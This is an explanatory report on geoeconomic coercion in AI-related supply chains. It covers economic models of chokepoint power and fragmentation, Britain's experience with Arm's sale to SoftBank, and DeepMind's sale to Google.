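The justification depends on the domestic platform improving as more firms use it. If it worked equally well with few users, the firms' outside option would be $80 million whatever the government did, and a subsidy or ban would achieve nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy is to do nothing when intervention cannot change the productivity or prices that firms would face after a cut-off. Their theory supports early help for industries with strong economies of scale, but not protection for every firm that a minister considers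 strategic.

### Why all countries insulate themselves

An *anti-coercion policy* is a subsidy or restriction meant to make an economy less vulnerable to a foreign cut-off. In the example, the small country's government can keep its firms off the foreign platform from the start. The domestic platform then grows, and the firms earn $80 million instead of the $60 million they would have kept after meeting the foreign demands.

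Every other small country faces the same choice. In the simplest version of the model, they all ban the foreign service completely, and the dominant country loses all its power. The table shows the result for each small country.

| Situation | Small country keeps | Dominant country receives |
|---|---|---|
| Open trade, no coercion | $100 million | $0 |
| Unlimited demands, no preparation | $60 million | $40 million |
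| Every country insulates itself | $80 million | $0 |
| Demands capped at 10 percent | $90 million | $10 million |

Each government has acted sensibly, yet the small countries are all worse off than they would have been without coercion, and the dominant country has gained nothing. (The table leaves out its ordinary profit from selling the service.)

The complete ban depends on the model's simplifications. The dominant country takes the whole gap, so a small country loses nothing by leaving. The small country also does not have to pay billions of dollars upfront for a domestic alternative. A government that had to build a chip plant first might well decide to stay dependent. Clayton and colleagues expect only a tendency towards fragmentation in their more general model.

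### Why restraint can pay

The last row of the table shows what happens if the dominant country can promise never to take more than 10 percent of its customers' profits. Each small country keeps $90 million, more than it would by insulating itself, so it remains a customer. The dominant country receives $10 million from each small country instead of nothing. In this example, any cap below 20 percent would keep the small countries as customers.

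Clayton and colleagues use this result to explain why the United States supported bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization. By accepting rules that limited its own behaviour, it gave other countries less reason to build alternatives.

But the promise is hard to keep. Once the small countries have let their own platforms decline, the dominant country could break it and demand $40 million. The model assumes the promise is binding, so it explains why a dominant country would want to commit itself but not how it could do so. A sudden order with no stated limits, such as the American one that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, makes such a promise harder to believe.

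Restraint also becomes more important as customers leave. Suppose half the small countries have left, and the smaller network is worth $85 million to each of the others. A 10 percent demand now reduces that to $76.5 million, so they do better by leaving too. A 5 percent demand would reduce it to $80.75 million, and they would stay. Clayton and colleagues call this process, in which one country's exit encourages the next, a "fragmentation doom loop".

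The small countries could also coordinate their defences. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models governments that announce supply targets and can then sign a trade agreement. It derives a target for each country that prevents coercion while restricting trade as little as possible. However, governments in the model can cheat on the agreement, for example through hidden subsidies.

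### Pressing a firm or its government

In the discussion so far, the dominant country has pressured firms, but it can also pressure their government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses ASML as an example. If the United States wants to stop the company's sales to China, it can threaten ASML itself or press the Dutch government to impose export controls.

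Firms are often easier to pressure than governments. When the United States asks a European company to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology firm, the company considers only its own costs. It ignores the loss to everyone else who uses Huawei's technology, which becomes less useful as each user leaves. A government would count that loss and ask for more in return.

However, a government can make concessions in one industry to protect another. This helps the United States change the behaviour of firms that do not depend on American inputs when other firms in the same country do.

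Domestic control therefore changes who bargains. A minister with a veto over a firm's exports can weigh the national interest in a way the firm cannot. But the United States can pressure that minister through any Dutch or British industry that needs American supplies, including those unrelated to chips.

### Power rises fastest near complete control

The gap between *V* and *V*<sup>o</sup> depends on how much of an input the dominant country supplies and how easily users can replace it. The *elasticity of substitution*, written *e* here, measures the second of these. In a standard model with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), the cost of making one unit of output is

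$$c = \Big(\sum_i a_i\,p_i^{\,1-e}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-e}}$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the price of input *i* and *a*<sub>i</sub> reflects how useful it is. Each input's share of spending equals its share of the sum in brackets. If a producer loses inputs that made up a share *s* of its spending, the sum shrinks by that share, and the new unit cost is

$$c' = c\,(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{e-1}}$$

The formula works only when *e* is greater than 1. The table shows how much unit cost rises.

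| Share of spending lost | *e* = 5 | *e* = 3 | *e* = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 19% | 41% | 143% |
| 85% | 61% | 158% | about 1,040% |
| 95% | 111% | 347% | about 4,560% |

With an elasticity of 5, losing a supplier with 95 percent of the market raises costs by 111 percent, while losing one with 85 percent raises them by 61 percent. A buyer who moves a tenth of its spending elsewhere therefore avoids 50 percentage points of the increase, but moving the next 35 percent avoids only another 42. *Geoeconomic Pressure*, by Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, describes a similar effect, in which a fall in control from 95 to 85 percent can reduce a dominant country's power as much as a fall from 85 to 50 percent.

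Countries that want more security at a modest price may therefore not need to match the dominant supplier or build a full regional chain at the cost that SIA and BCG estimated. A second supplier with 10 percent of the market may be enough to resist most demands. At an elasticity of 5, withholding the 5 percent of the AI chip market that Kendall wanted for Britain would raise buyers' costs by only about 1.3 percent.

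As *e* falls towards 1, the predicted cost increases become absurdly large. With an elasticity of 1.01, losing inputs worth 1 percent of spending makes output 2.7 times as expensive, and with 1.001 it makes output about 23,000 times as expensive. At exactly 1, production needs every input, so losing any of them stops it. Gallium in certain chips is close to this case, so its tiny share of spending is almost useless for predicting how much damage a cut-off would do.

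### What domestic suppliers change

Clayton and colleagues apply the same formula to a country's imports, but they also allow its firms to switch to domestic suppliers. Let *m* be the share of a type of input that the country imports, *s* the share of those imports that the dominant country controls, and *d* the elasticity of substitution between domestic and imported inputs. The cost of that type of input is then multiplied by

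$$\Big[\,1-m+m\,(1-s)^{\frac{d-1}{e-1}}\Big]^{\frac{1}{1-d}}$$

For goods and non-financial services, the model uses *e* = 6 and *d* = 3. If the dominant country controls 95 percent of imports and cuts off supply, imported inputs become 82 percent more expensive. But the average country buys only 21 percent of these inputs abroad, so their overall cost rises by 8.3 percent. At 85 percent control the increase is 6.1 percent, and at 50 percent it is 2.6 percent. Domestic suppliers make the loss much smaller and make the dominant country's power less sensitive to its last few points of market share.

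Finance behaves differently because it is hard to replace. With *e* = 1.78, *d* = 0.89 and 17 percent of services imported, the overall cost of finance rises by 17 percent at 50 percent control, 59 percent at 85 percent and 118 percent at 95 percent. The advice to build a small alternative is therefore strongest where buyers have few substitutes.

### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

To turn these costs into a measure of power, Clayton and colleagues weight each type of input by its share of total spending and calculate the effect on profits. They assume returns to scale at which a 1 percent rise in a firm's overall input costs reduces its profits by about 4 percent.

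They use 2019 data to estimate the power of the United States and China, each acting alone and with a group of partners. The American group includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and China's consists of Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran. For a country with average spending shares, their formula gives the following losses in log points, which are close to percentages of profit when small.

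| Who cuts off supply | Loss from goods and other services | Loss from finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| United States and partners | 11.0 | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| China alone | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| China and partners | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Clayton and colleagues conclude that American power relies on finance and Chinese power on manufacturing. The claim about China is clear in this example, since finance provides only about a tenth of its power. The claim about the United States needs some qualification, because goods and other services provide more than half of American power. Finance provides about two-fifths, though it makes up only 5 percent of spending. Individual countries can differ a lot from this average.

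In the model, losing supplies from the United States and all its partners would cost the average country only about 3 percent of its income, because profits make up only about a fifth of national income. Among the 14 countries ranked by how much power the United States is estimated to have over them, Mexico comes first. China comes last, mainly because it makes so much for itself. American chip controls therefore target the country on the list that depends least on the United States overall.

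The United States has about seven times as much power with its partners as alone. This figure assumes that they all cooperate, but the Dutch government has openly resisted some American controls. If a coalition supplies 95 percent of an input and a member that supplies 10 percent stays out, the coalition controls only 85 percent and loses much of its power. A small partner can therefore add far more to the coalition's power than its size suggests, which may be one reason Congress has offered allies time to align their rules before acting alone.

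Russia provides a partial test of the theory. The American group's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from around 93 percent before 2014 to about 84 percent as Russia prepared for further sanctions. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the group's financial power over Russia roughly halved, which might help explain the muted effect of the 2022 sanctions. By their formula, however, the smaller share alone would have reduced that power by only about a third, and the rest of the decline comes from Russia buying less finance abroad. The data are also poor. One source they checked shows a fairly stable share, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

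### What the model leaves out about AI

The paper does not estimate anyone's power over AI. Its main results group all goods and non-financial services into one category, and a more detailed version splits them into 44. The paper acknowledges that this grouping may hide China's control of rare earths and other minerals used to make semiconductors. A finer breakdown would need domestic production figures that most countries do not have.

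The same mechanism probably applies to AI. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) names AI as a field where economies of scale are likely to create dependence. Akimitsu cites research by Korinek and Vipra, who found that economies of scale in computing, data and talent push the market for AI models towards concentration.

But American power over AI users also depends on how easily they can replace American products, so it can't be calculated from market share alone. If buyers lost Nvidia's 86 percent of the accelerator supply, the CES formula implies that their costs would rise by 63 percent with an elasticity of 5, and by more than 1,100 percent with the elasticity used for finance.

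Such estimates are also hard to check against events, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) cites a dataset of 1,412 sanctions cases from 1945 to 2005, of which 567 were threats that never led to sanctions. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues used a language model to search company earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of pressure, and it flagged around 30,000 documents. Chinese firms reported doing more research at home in response to American chip controls, as the theory predicts, though companies may exaggerate such efforts to please investors or their government.

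### More than one dominant country

The model has one dominant country, but the AI supply chain has at least two, the United States in chips and China in minerals. Clayton and colleagues leave competition between dominant countries to future research.

A second dominant country could help the smaller ones. If China offers a usable alternative to an American product, buyers can switch, so the United States can demand less of them. China does not necessarily gain the power that the United States loses, because a supplier with 10 percent of the market has little power over anyone. But each supplier might insist that its customers stop buying from the other. Smaller countries would then have to choose one, and neither choice would improve their position much.

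### Countries that are not alike

The small countries in the basic model are identical, so they all make the same choice. Real countries differ in size, wealth and what they already produce. A large economy can support its own cloud companies and perhaps its own chipmakers, while a small one might spend heavily on an alternative that its firms would hardly want to use. Large countries are therefore more likely to leave the shared network first, which would make it less valuable to the small countries that cannot afford to follow.

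The model also treats each government as a single decision-maker with clear aims. In *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*, a response to a related paper by the same three economists, Frieden (2026) objects that outsiders may have no way of knowing how much a government values its geopolitical goals. He adds that a threat works only if it affects people who can change the policy. For example, a cut-off that ruins a country's software firms may achieve little if the army sets the policy.

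### How quickly buyers can adapt

Clayton and colleagues describe their estimates as medium-run, meaning that firms have time to find other suppliers but the economy does not have time to create new industries. Losses immediately after a cut-off would be larger. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) studies this immediate period with a model in which prices do not adjust at all.

If the elasticity for goods were 2, the lowest value Clayton and colleagues test, instead of 6, China's power from goods over the average country would be about five times as large. An elasticity of 6 may be reasonable for goods in general, but it is far too high for a chipmaker that needs a new EUV machine this year.

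The error may go the other way over longer periods, because pressure encourages people to invent substitutes. Frieden gives the example of Nazi Germany, which developed polyurethane to replace rubber and methadone to replace opium. A single elasticity cannot describe both the first months of a cut-off and the decade after it.

The estimates also leave out most effects that pass from one industry to another. According to the study of India, the damage depends partly on whether the industries that lose an input supply many others, and goods diverted to third countries may reach the target indirectly. Damage to other industries makes a cut-off of AI chips more harmful than the formula implies, while indirect supply makes it less harmful.

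### Retaliation through another chokepoint

In the model, each foreign firm is so small that the dominant country can cut it off at no cost to itself, so its threats are always believable. Real cut-offs cost the seller revenue, as export controls did for American chip companies. Frieden points out that the goods a target most needs may also be the ones that earn the seller's exporters the most. Nvidia's best chips are an example.

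Targets can also retaliate. The small country that would lose $40 million a year without the foreign platform might, for example, refine a metal that the dominant country needs. If losing the metal would cost the dominant country $50 million, it would lose more by cutting off the platform than it could gain from its demands. The small country might then refuse to pay anything, even though its outside option has not improved.

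This is close to the position of the United States and China, which have restricted sales to each other of chips and gallium, respectively. The Belfer Center's *Introducing New Paper Weaponized Interdependence*, in which Farrell and Newman presented their 2019 article, already described a world of "targeting, counter-targeting and decoupling". Both sides might hold back because they depend on each other, or each might rush to replace what it buys from the other before the next dispute. The model cannot predict which is more likely, because only one country in it can make threats.

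## Arm: sold to SoftBank, listed in New York

British arguments about leverage often involve Arm, the Cambridge chip designer that SoftBank of Japan bought in 2016. "It gave Britain real strength," said Hermann Hauser, one of Arm's founders, after SoftBank announced the deal. In *Arm, the UK and Apple*, a newsletter history of the sale, Babbage quotes Hauser but concludes that the sale did less damage than its critics claimed. Ten years of records now make it possible to check much of what each side expected.

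### What Arm sells

Arm designs central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a device's software, and licenses the designs to other companies. A customer usually signs a multi-year licence and pays a royalty on every chip that contains Arm's technology. Because many customers share the cost of each design, a customer pays a fraction of what it would spend developing its own.

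More than 99 percent of the smartphones sold in the year to March 2026 contained Arm-based processors, according to Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026). Arm has also become important to AI data centres, where CPUs work alongside accelerators. Jadeja reports in *Arm Stock Could Have Another Big Year After 5 Straight Quarters* (2026) that Arm's share of servers at the largest cloud companies rose from 15 percent in 2024 to more than 50 percent in 2025.

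Arm's customers include companies that compete with each other, such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, and they also tell Arm about chips they have not yet released. For most of its history, Arm protected its neutrality by not selling its own chips.

### The sale to SoftBank

Arm's shares traded in London and on the American exchange Nasdaq from 1998. On 18 July 2016, less than four weeks after Britain voted to leave the European Union, SoftBank offered to buy Arm for £24 billion in cash, 43 percent more than its market value of £16.8 billion. About 95 percent of voting shareholders accepted, according to IT Pro's *ARM shareholders approve SoftBank takeover*.

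Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder, had already been to Downing Street. Babbage, drawing on Lionel Barber's biography of Son, describes a meeting on 13 July with Jeremy Heywood, Britain's most senior civil servant. Son said he would bid only with the government's full support. Heywood asked for more jobs and a guarantee that the headquarters would stay in Cambridge. Arm's executives had suggested increasing the workforce by 80 percent, but Son offered to double it because that sounded better.

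Heywood got these promises although ministers had little power to stop the sale. They could intervene on competition or national security grounds, but SoftBank did not compete with Arm, and Babbage thinks the courts would have rejected a security objection to a Japanese buyer. Son wanted the government's goodwill, which gave Heywood more influence than the law did.

Paul Myners, a former City minister, said that decisions about Arm would move from Cambridge to Tokyo and that SoftBank's promises were "probably not legally enforceable", BusinessDay reported.

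### Whether SoftBank kept its promises

Myners was wrong about enforcement, because SoftBank gave *post-offer undertakings*, which are binding. British takeover rules also let a bidder state only what it intends to do. Osborne Clarke's *First scheme of arrangement including post-offer undertakings sanctioned by the court* explains that such a statement must be accurate when the bidder makes it, but the bidder can later change its mind. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) lists three undertakings SoftBank gave: it would at least double Arm's British staff within five years, increase its staff elsewhere, and keep the headquarters in Cambridge for five years.

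SoftBank had to report its progress to the Takeover Panel, which supervises British takeovers, and hired the accountants Grant Thornton to audit the results, according to Meyer (2016). According to City AM's *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May*, SoftBank also promised to keep technical employees at 76.7 percent of the total, so it could not meet the target by hiring mostly sales or office staff.

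| Date | Arm's staff in Britain |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 1,749 |
| After one year | 2,173 |
| September 2020 | nearly 3,000 |
| 2021 | more than 3,500 |
| October 2022 | about 2,800 |
| Year to March 2026 | roughly 4,000–4,500 |

SoftBank met the target in 2021, and the undertakings then expired. In March 2022 Arm announced job cuts. By October it had cut about 700 jobs in Britain and 550 elsewhere, according to UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank’s 2016 pledge* (2022). Arm was cutting jobs worldwide after a planned sale to Nvidia had collapsed, so the end of the undertakings may not explain the British cuts. The headline of City AM's *Chip designer Arm’s workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise* is misleading, since the article says that Arm's global workforce fell by about 18 percent from a peak of 6,950. Britain had about half of those employees and 56 percent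 of the cuts, so it did somewhat worse than other countries.

Arm has since hired many more people. The last row of the table is an estimate based on Arm's average global workforce of 9,024 and Babbage's statement that slightly under half of its employees are in Britain. Babbage considers this about the same proportion as in 2016, but the 2016 share was probably lower. City AM's *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs* gives 4,401 employees in total at the time of the sale, which puts the British share at 40 percent. The figures in IT Pro's *ARM hires 1,000 staff after SoftBank buy-out* imply 44 percent.

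It is harder to say how many of these jobs exist because of the undertakings. If Arm's British staff had grown by the 80 percent the executives suggested, it would have had about 3,150 people in Britain by 2021, only 350 fewer than Son promised. But the executives suggested that figure as part of the sale, and an independent Arm might have hired more or fewer people.

### Nvidia's bid

In September 2020 SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to Nvidia for $40 billion. *Why Nvidia’s purchase of Arm worries the U.K. tech sector* (Kahn, 2020) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, offered to build an AI research centre and a supercomputer in Cambridge but gave no figure for jobs.

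Hauser asked Boris Johnson, then prime minister, to block the sale unless Nvidia guaranteed jobs in Cambridge and gave up any preferential access to Arm's technology. He also wanted British companies to be exempt from American export controls. Otherwise, he said, decisions about their exports of products containing Arm's designs would be made "in the White House and not in Downing Street". Simon Segars, then Arm's chief executive, replied that American controls depended on where Arm designed and licensed its technology, not on who owned the company. Most of the technology came from outside the United States and was largely not subject to those controls.

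According to fDi Intelligence, a magazine about foreign investment, regulators in Britain, the United States and Europe examined the deal mainly because Nvidia could have restricted its rivals' access to Arm's designs. The British government also began an in-depth national security review, the first time any deal had reached this stage. In February 2022 Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the sale, by then worth $66 billion, citing "significant regulatory challenges".

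Arm's owner, SoftBank, was Japanese, so British ownership cannot explain why the sale to Nvidia failed. Foreign competition authorities, including American ones, helped stop it. Britain also had a say, although neither the buyer nor the seller was British. The companies abandoned the deal before Britain finished its security review, so nobody knows whether that review alone would have stopped it.

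### A listing in New York and a chip of its own

British ministers then tried to persuade SoftBank to list Arm in London. SoftBank chose the United States, where investors valued technology companies more highly. Arm returned to Nasdaq in September 2023 at a valuation of about £40 billion, and SoftBank kept 90 percent of the shares, according to MoneyWeek's *How Britain abandoned its technology companies* (2026).

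In March 2026 Arm announced the first chip of its own, a data-centre processor called the AGI CPU. Its lead customer is Meta. Jadeja reports that Arm plans to deliver the first chips in early 2027 and expects up to $2 billion in revenue from them over two financial years.

Arm now competes with some of the companies that license its designs. In its 2026 filing to American investors, Arm warned that these customers might stop sharing their plans, develop their own designs or sue it. Tim Culpan and Jon Y, two podcasters cited by Babbage, argue that Arm's refusal to sell chips used to work as a "poison pill" against takeovers by chipmakers, because regulators would step in to protect its neutrality. If Arm gives up that neutrality, regulators will have less reason to block the next chipmaker that tries to buy it.

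SoftBank is also a less neutral owner than it was in 2016. Its AI computing business is now an Arm customer. In April 2026 Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive, took on a second, part-time job running SoftBank Group International, which manages some of SoftBank's other companies. Arm says the appointment should bring it closer to those companies but acknowledges that it could create conflicts of interest. If British pension funds had owned Arm instead, they would have had no AI companies with which Arm could build closer ties, though they might well have wanted it to sell chips for the extra profit.

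### What changed in each kind of control

Of the five kinds of control, the sale directly changed only Arm's share ownership and its listing.

| Kind of control | Around the time of the sale | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share ownership | Many investors, British and foreign | SoftBank has control |
| Listing | London and Nasdaq | Nasdaq |
| Headquarters and staff | Cambridge; 40–44% of staff in Britain | Cambridge; slightly under half of staff in Britain |
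| Law binding the technology | Mostly outside American export controls (as of 2020) | British and American controls both restrict the fastest designs |
| Production | Customers arrange it | Customers arrange it, except for Arm's own chip |

Arm's headquarters is still in Cambridge five years after SoftBank's promise expired, but the company probably makes many important decisions elsewhere. According to Babbage, none of Arm's directors in 2026 seems to live in Britain, and all except Son seem to live in the United States. Myners was therefore right that decisions would leave Cambridge, though most seem to have gone to America instead of Tokyo.

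Research has moved in the same direction. Arm developed its new chip in Texas, where it has had a design centre since the late 1990s, and Segars spent much of his Arm career in Silicon Valley. So Arm was moving towards its American customers long before the sale, and it would have had the same commercial reasons if it had stayed listed in London. SoftBank may have sped this up, but the evidence does not show by how much.

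The sale probably had little direct effect on tax. Arm made a pre-tax profit of $960 million in the year to March 2026. If Britain had taxed all of it at 25 percent, the Treasury would have received $240 million, whoever owned the shares. The true figure is probably lower, because Arm also earns profits abroad and receives tax credits for research. The Treasury also collects income tax from Arm's British employees, whose number has more than doubled since 2016.

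### Export rules and Chinese customers

American and British rules limit what Arm can sell to China. Arm's *Form 20-F* (2025), an annual filing for American investors, says the company is "unlikely" to get a licence from either country for some of its fastest Neoverse data-centre designs. Britain aligned its rules on advanced computing with the American ones in May 2025.

The restrictions have not cost Arm much so far. It offers Chinese customers slower designs that fall below the limits, and it says that being unable to sell the faster ones has had no material effect on its business.

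Hauser's fear that Washington would decide what Arm could sell to China has therefore partly come true, even though Nvidia never bought the company. A British owner would not have prevented this, because American rules already apply to some foreign products. Arm warns that the United States could extend those rules to more of Arm's designs.

If American controls depend on where Arm designs its technology, as Segars's reply to Hauser suggests, then each project that moves from Cambridge to Texas gives the United States more control and Britain less, even if Arm's ownership does not change.

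Owning Arm gives little control over its business in China. Arm reaches Chinese customers through a separate company, Arm China, which is one of Arm's five largest sources of revenue. Neither Arm nor SoftBank controls how Arm China operates.

### Whether Arm could have given Britain leverage

Britain has less leverage than one might expect from Arm's share of the smartphone market, because Arm's customers would have several options if Britain cut them off.

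A phone maker that lost access to new Arm designs could keep making chips from old ones, at least for a while. Babbage argues that withholding designs is therefore far less effective than withholding finished chips.

Arm's dispute with Qualcomm shows how well a licence can protect a customer. Qualcomm bought Nuvia, a start-up that had developed technology under an Arm licence. Arm ended that licence in 2022, saying Nuvia had not obtained Arm's consent to transfer it, and sued to make the two companies destroy the technology. In December 2024 a jury found that Qualcomm's own licence covered the technology. A judge decided the remaining issue in Qualcomm's favour in 2025, and Arm has appealed. A government would be in a stronger position than Arm was, because an export ban could override a private contract. But customers abroad could ignore the ban and keep using designs they already had, and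 Britain would need help from foreign courts or governments to stop them.

Customers could also switch to RISC-V, a free alternative to Arm's technology that anyone can use to design a processor. Switching would be expensive because so much software runs on Arm-based chips, but Arm warns that competitors may be able to use AI to convert this software quickly. That would make it easier for customers to leave Arm.

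Britain can still refuse export licences for technology that Arm designs in Cambridge, whoever owns the company. More seriously, Britain has lost influence over where Arm puts its next design team, and British export law will matter less if Arm does its most valuable work in Texas. SoftBank's undertakings covered the number and type of jobs in Britain but not which products Arm would design there.

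### How much money Britain missed

People who regret the sale often point to the rise in Arm's value from £24 billion in 2016 to about £278 billion in June 2026, a nearly twelvefold increase. Its value has since fallen by half. At $173.82 a share, the price Jadeja gives on 7 December, Arm is worth about $184 billion, or £138 billion at June's exchange rate, a little under six times what SoftBank paid. In February it was worth only $133 billion, according to Stock Analysis' *Arm Holdings plc (ARM)* (2026).

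Most of this gain would not have gone to the British public even if Arm had stayed independent. Babbage has not seen the shareholder register but guesses that foreigners held a large proportion of the shares in 2016, perhaps a majority. The largest known British holder was the Edinburgh fund manager Baillie Gifford, with more than 10 percent. MoneyWeek reports that James Anderson, a manager at Baillie Gifford, bitterly criticised the sale and called Arm "Britain's sole serious shot at building a global tech giant". Other British fund managers were glad to sell. If the 95 percent in favour refers to shares, Baillie Gifford cannot have voted its whole stake against the offer.

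The sellers also received £24 billion in cash, which would have grown to about £48 billion by late 2026 if invested at 7 percent a year. The table subtracts this amount from Arm's value and shows what British residents would have missed if they had owned 30 or 50 percent of the company throughout. Both ownership shares are assumptions, and all the values use June's exchange rate.

| Date in 2026 | Arm's value | Value minus £48 billion | British loss at 30% | British loss at 50% |
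|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | £100 billion | £52 billion | £16 billion | £26 billion |
| June | £278 billion | £230 billion | £69 billion | £115 billion |
| December | £138 billion | £90 billion | £27 billion | £45 billion |

These sums are large, but the estimate varies more than fourfold depending on the month used. Nearly all of the missed gain also came after the New York listing in September 2023. By that month, an investor who had sold and earned 7 percent a year would have turned each £24 into £38.50, while the same holding in Arm would have been worth about £40. British investors could buy Arm's shares again after the listing, although SoftBank had put only a tenth of them on sale.

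Much of Arm's present value also depends on investors' hopes for AI. Its shares cost 68 times the profit that analysts expect, compared with 21 to 23 times for large American companies. At 23 times expected profit, Arm would be worth about £47 billion, slightly less than the sellers' reinvested cash. This is a harsh test, because a fast-growing company deserves a higher price than an average one, but it shows how much of the supposed loss could disappear if investors became less optimistic about AI.

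### Whether Arm would have grown as much in London

All the estimates in the table depend on a London-listed Arm doing as well as the real one, which Babbage thinks very unlikely. SoftBank let Arm spend heavily on new products, and Babbage doubts that stock market investors would have accepted the losses. Shortly before the sale, a London fund manager complained to Segars that Arm's profit margins had slipped slightly. The manager was told that the company was investing, and asked when "the harvesting" would begin. British pension funds were also moving money from shares into government bonds at the time, MoneyWeek says, so Arm could not have counted on them as patient investors.

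SoftBank's money probably helped Arm, but Arm's rise since 2023 owes a great deal to the AI boom. Demand for AI data centres would have grown whoever owned Arm. The company was already dominant in smartphones before SoftBank bought it, and Baillie Gifford was willing to wait for long-term growth. Under SoftBank, Arm's value rose by only about 8 percent a year between the sale and the 2023 listing, and the company spent part of that time preparing for a sale to Nvidia that never happened.

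### What a veto in 2016 could have secured

Vetoing the sale would have kept Arm's shares trading in London, at least for a time, and prevented SoftBank from gaining control. Arm would have been more independent of SoftBank's other AI businesses, and more of its directors might have stayed in Britain. If its value were anywhere near today's, it would also have been one of the largest companies on the London exchange, which has very few technology firms.

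But ministers would first have needed a new law, since the current investment screening rules date from 2021. Babbage doubts that Parliament would have passed one in the weeks after the Brexit vote, or that the law would have been compatible with the EU rules that still applied. Arm's shareholders would have lost a £7.2 billion premium and had good reason to fight the decision.

A veto of the SoftBank sale could not have made Arm's shareholders British or kept them from selling their shares to foreigners. The board could still have moved the listing to New York and opened more offices in Texas. American export rules would have applied to the same technology. In 2020, Nvidia could have made its offer directly to Arm's shareholders, and competition authorities would have had the same reasons to object.

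The government would also have given up SoftBank's undertakings to double Arm's British workforce and keep its headquarters in Cambridge. An independent Arm would have had no obligation to do either, and ministers would have had nothing to offer in return for such a promise. They might have done better to ask SoftBank for more, such as a longer commitment or a guarantee that Arm would design some of its most advanced products in Britain. Son had come to Downing Street seeking the government's support and readily agreed to what Heywood asked for.

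## DeepMind, Graphcore and the supply of capital to young AI firms

Arm was already profitable when SoftBank bought it, so it could have survived without a buyer. Many younger AI firms could not, because they spend heavily for years before they earn much. If a minister blocks the sale of one, the country might be left with a strong company, a weak one or none. Supporters and critics of domestic ownership disagree largely about which outcome is most likely.

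### DeepMind's options in 2014

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory founded in 2010, sold itself to Google in January 2014 for about £400 million, or $650 million. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group, the British government made no formal statement about the sale, and only one parliamentary debate that year mentioned DeepMind. In 2018 the British investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it should still try to buy DeepMind back.

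The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* describes a bidding war for DeepMind between Google, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Facebook offered more money than Google, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. But Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, chose Google mainly because he trusted it to provide enough computing power. All three bidders were based in the United States, so a government that wanted to keep DeepMind British-owned would have had to block them all.

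DeepMind would then have needed money from somewhere else. It had built a program that learned to play Atari games, but it had no product to sell. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, more than Google had paid for the whole company, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt that year. Probably no British investor would have covered losses like these. An independent DeepMind could have spent less, but it would have had less computing power for its research.

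OpenAI is probably the closest comparison to DeepMind. It began in 2015 as an independent American non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, partly to pay for computing. If DeepMind had followed the same path, it might have kept more independence than it did under Google, but it would probably still have relied on an American technology company.

### What Google's ownership changed

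DeepMind operated largely independently for several years while using Google's money and hardware, according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. To make that independence formal, its managers proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, but Google ended the talks in April 2021 (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*). An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI lab.

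Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive in August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in California, took over daily operations. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving away from London. Google denied this and said Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

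Google also decides whom DeepMind works for. In February 2025 it dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked the company to reconsider, and some London staff began trying to unionise. Google's decisions are good evidence that ownership matters, although a British owner might have made the same ones, and a British government might well have wanted DeepMind to work on defence.

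Britain has at least kept a leading laboratory. AI Now cites a 2023 estimate that Britain had 7.2 percent of the citations in the top 100 recent AI papers, but only 1.9 percent without DeepMind. Since DeepMind did much of this research on Google's computers, a British-owned DeepMind might not have done as well.

### Where DeepMind's people went

Former DeepMind staff have started other companies in Britain. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver, who had helped make many of DeepMind's best-known breakthroughs, was founding Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion, more than Google paid for DeepMind. Muvija M of Reuters described it as Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first major fundraising). In 2021 DeepMind itself spun out Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to find new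 drugs.

Ineffable still depends mostly on foreign capital. Two American firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion. Google also invested, and Nvidia's venture arm provided at least $250 million, according to a report cited by Quartz (2026). The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, about 2 percent of the total, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund also took part. An investment director at the bank told UKTN (2026) that it wanted to help such businesses "scale and stay in the UK".

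Other people left the country or joined foreign companies. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, started Inflection AI in California, and the former DeepMind researcher Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral in Paris. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, left for Anthropic in June 2026.

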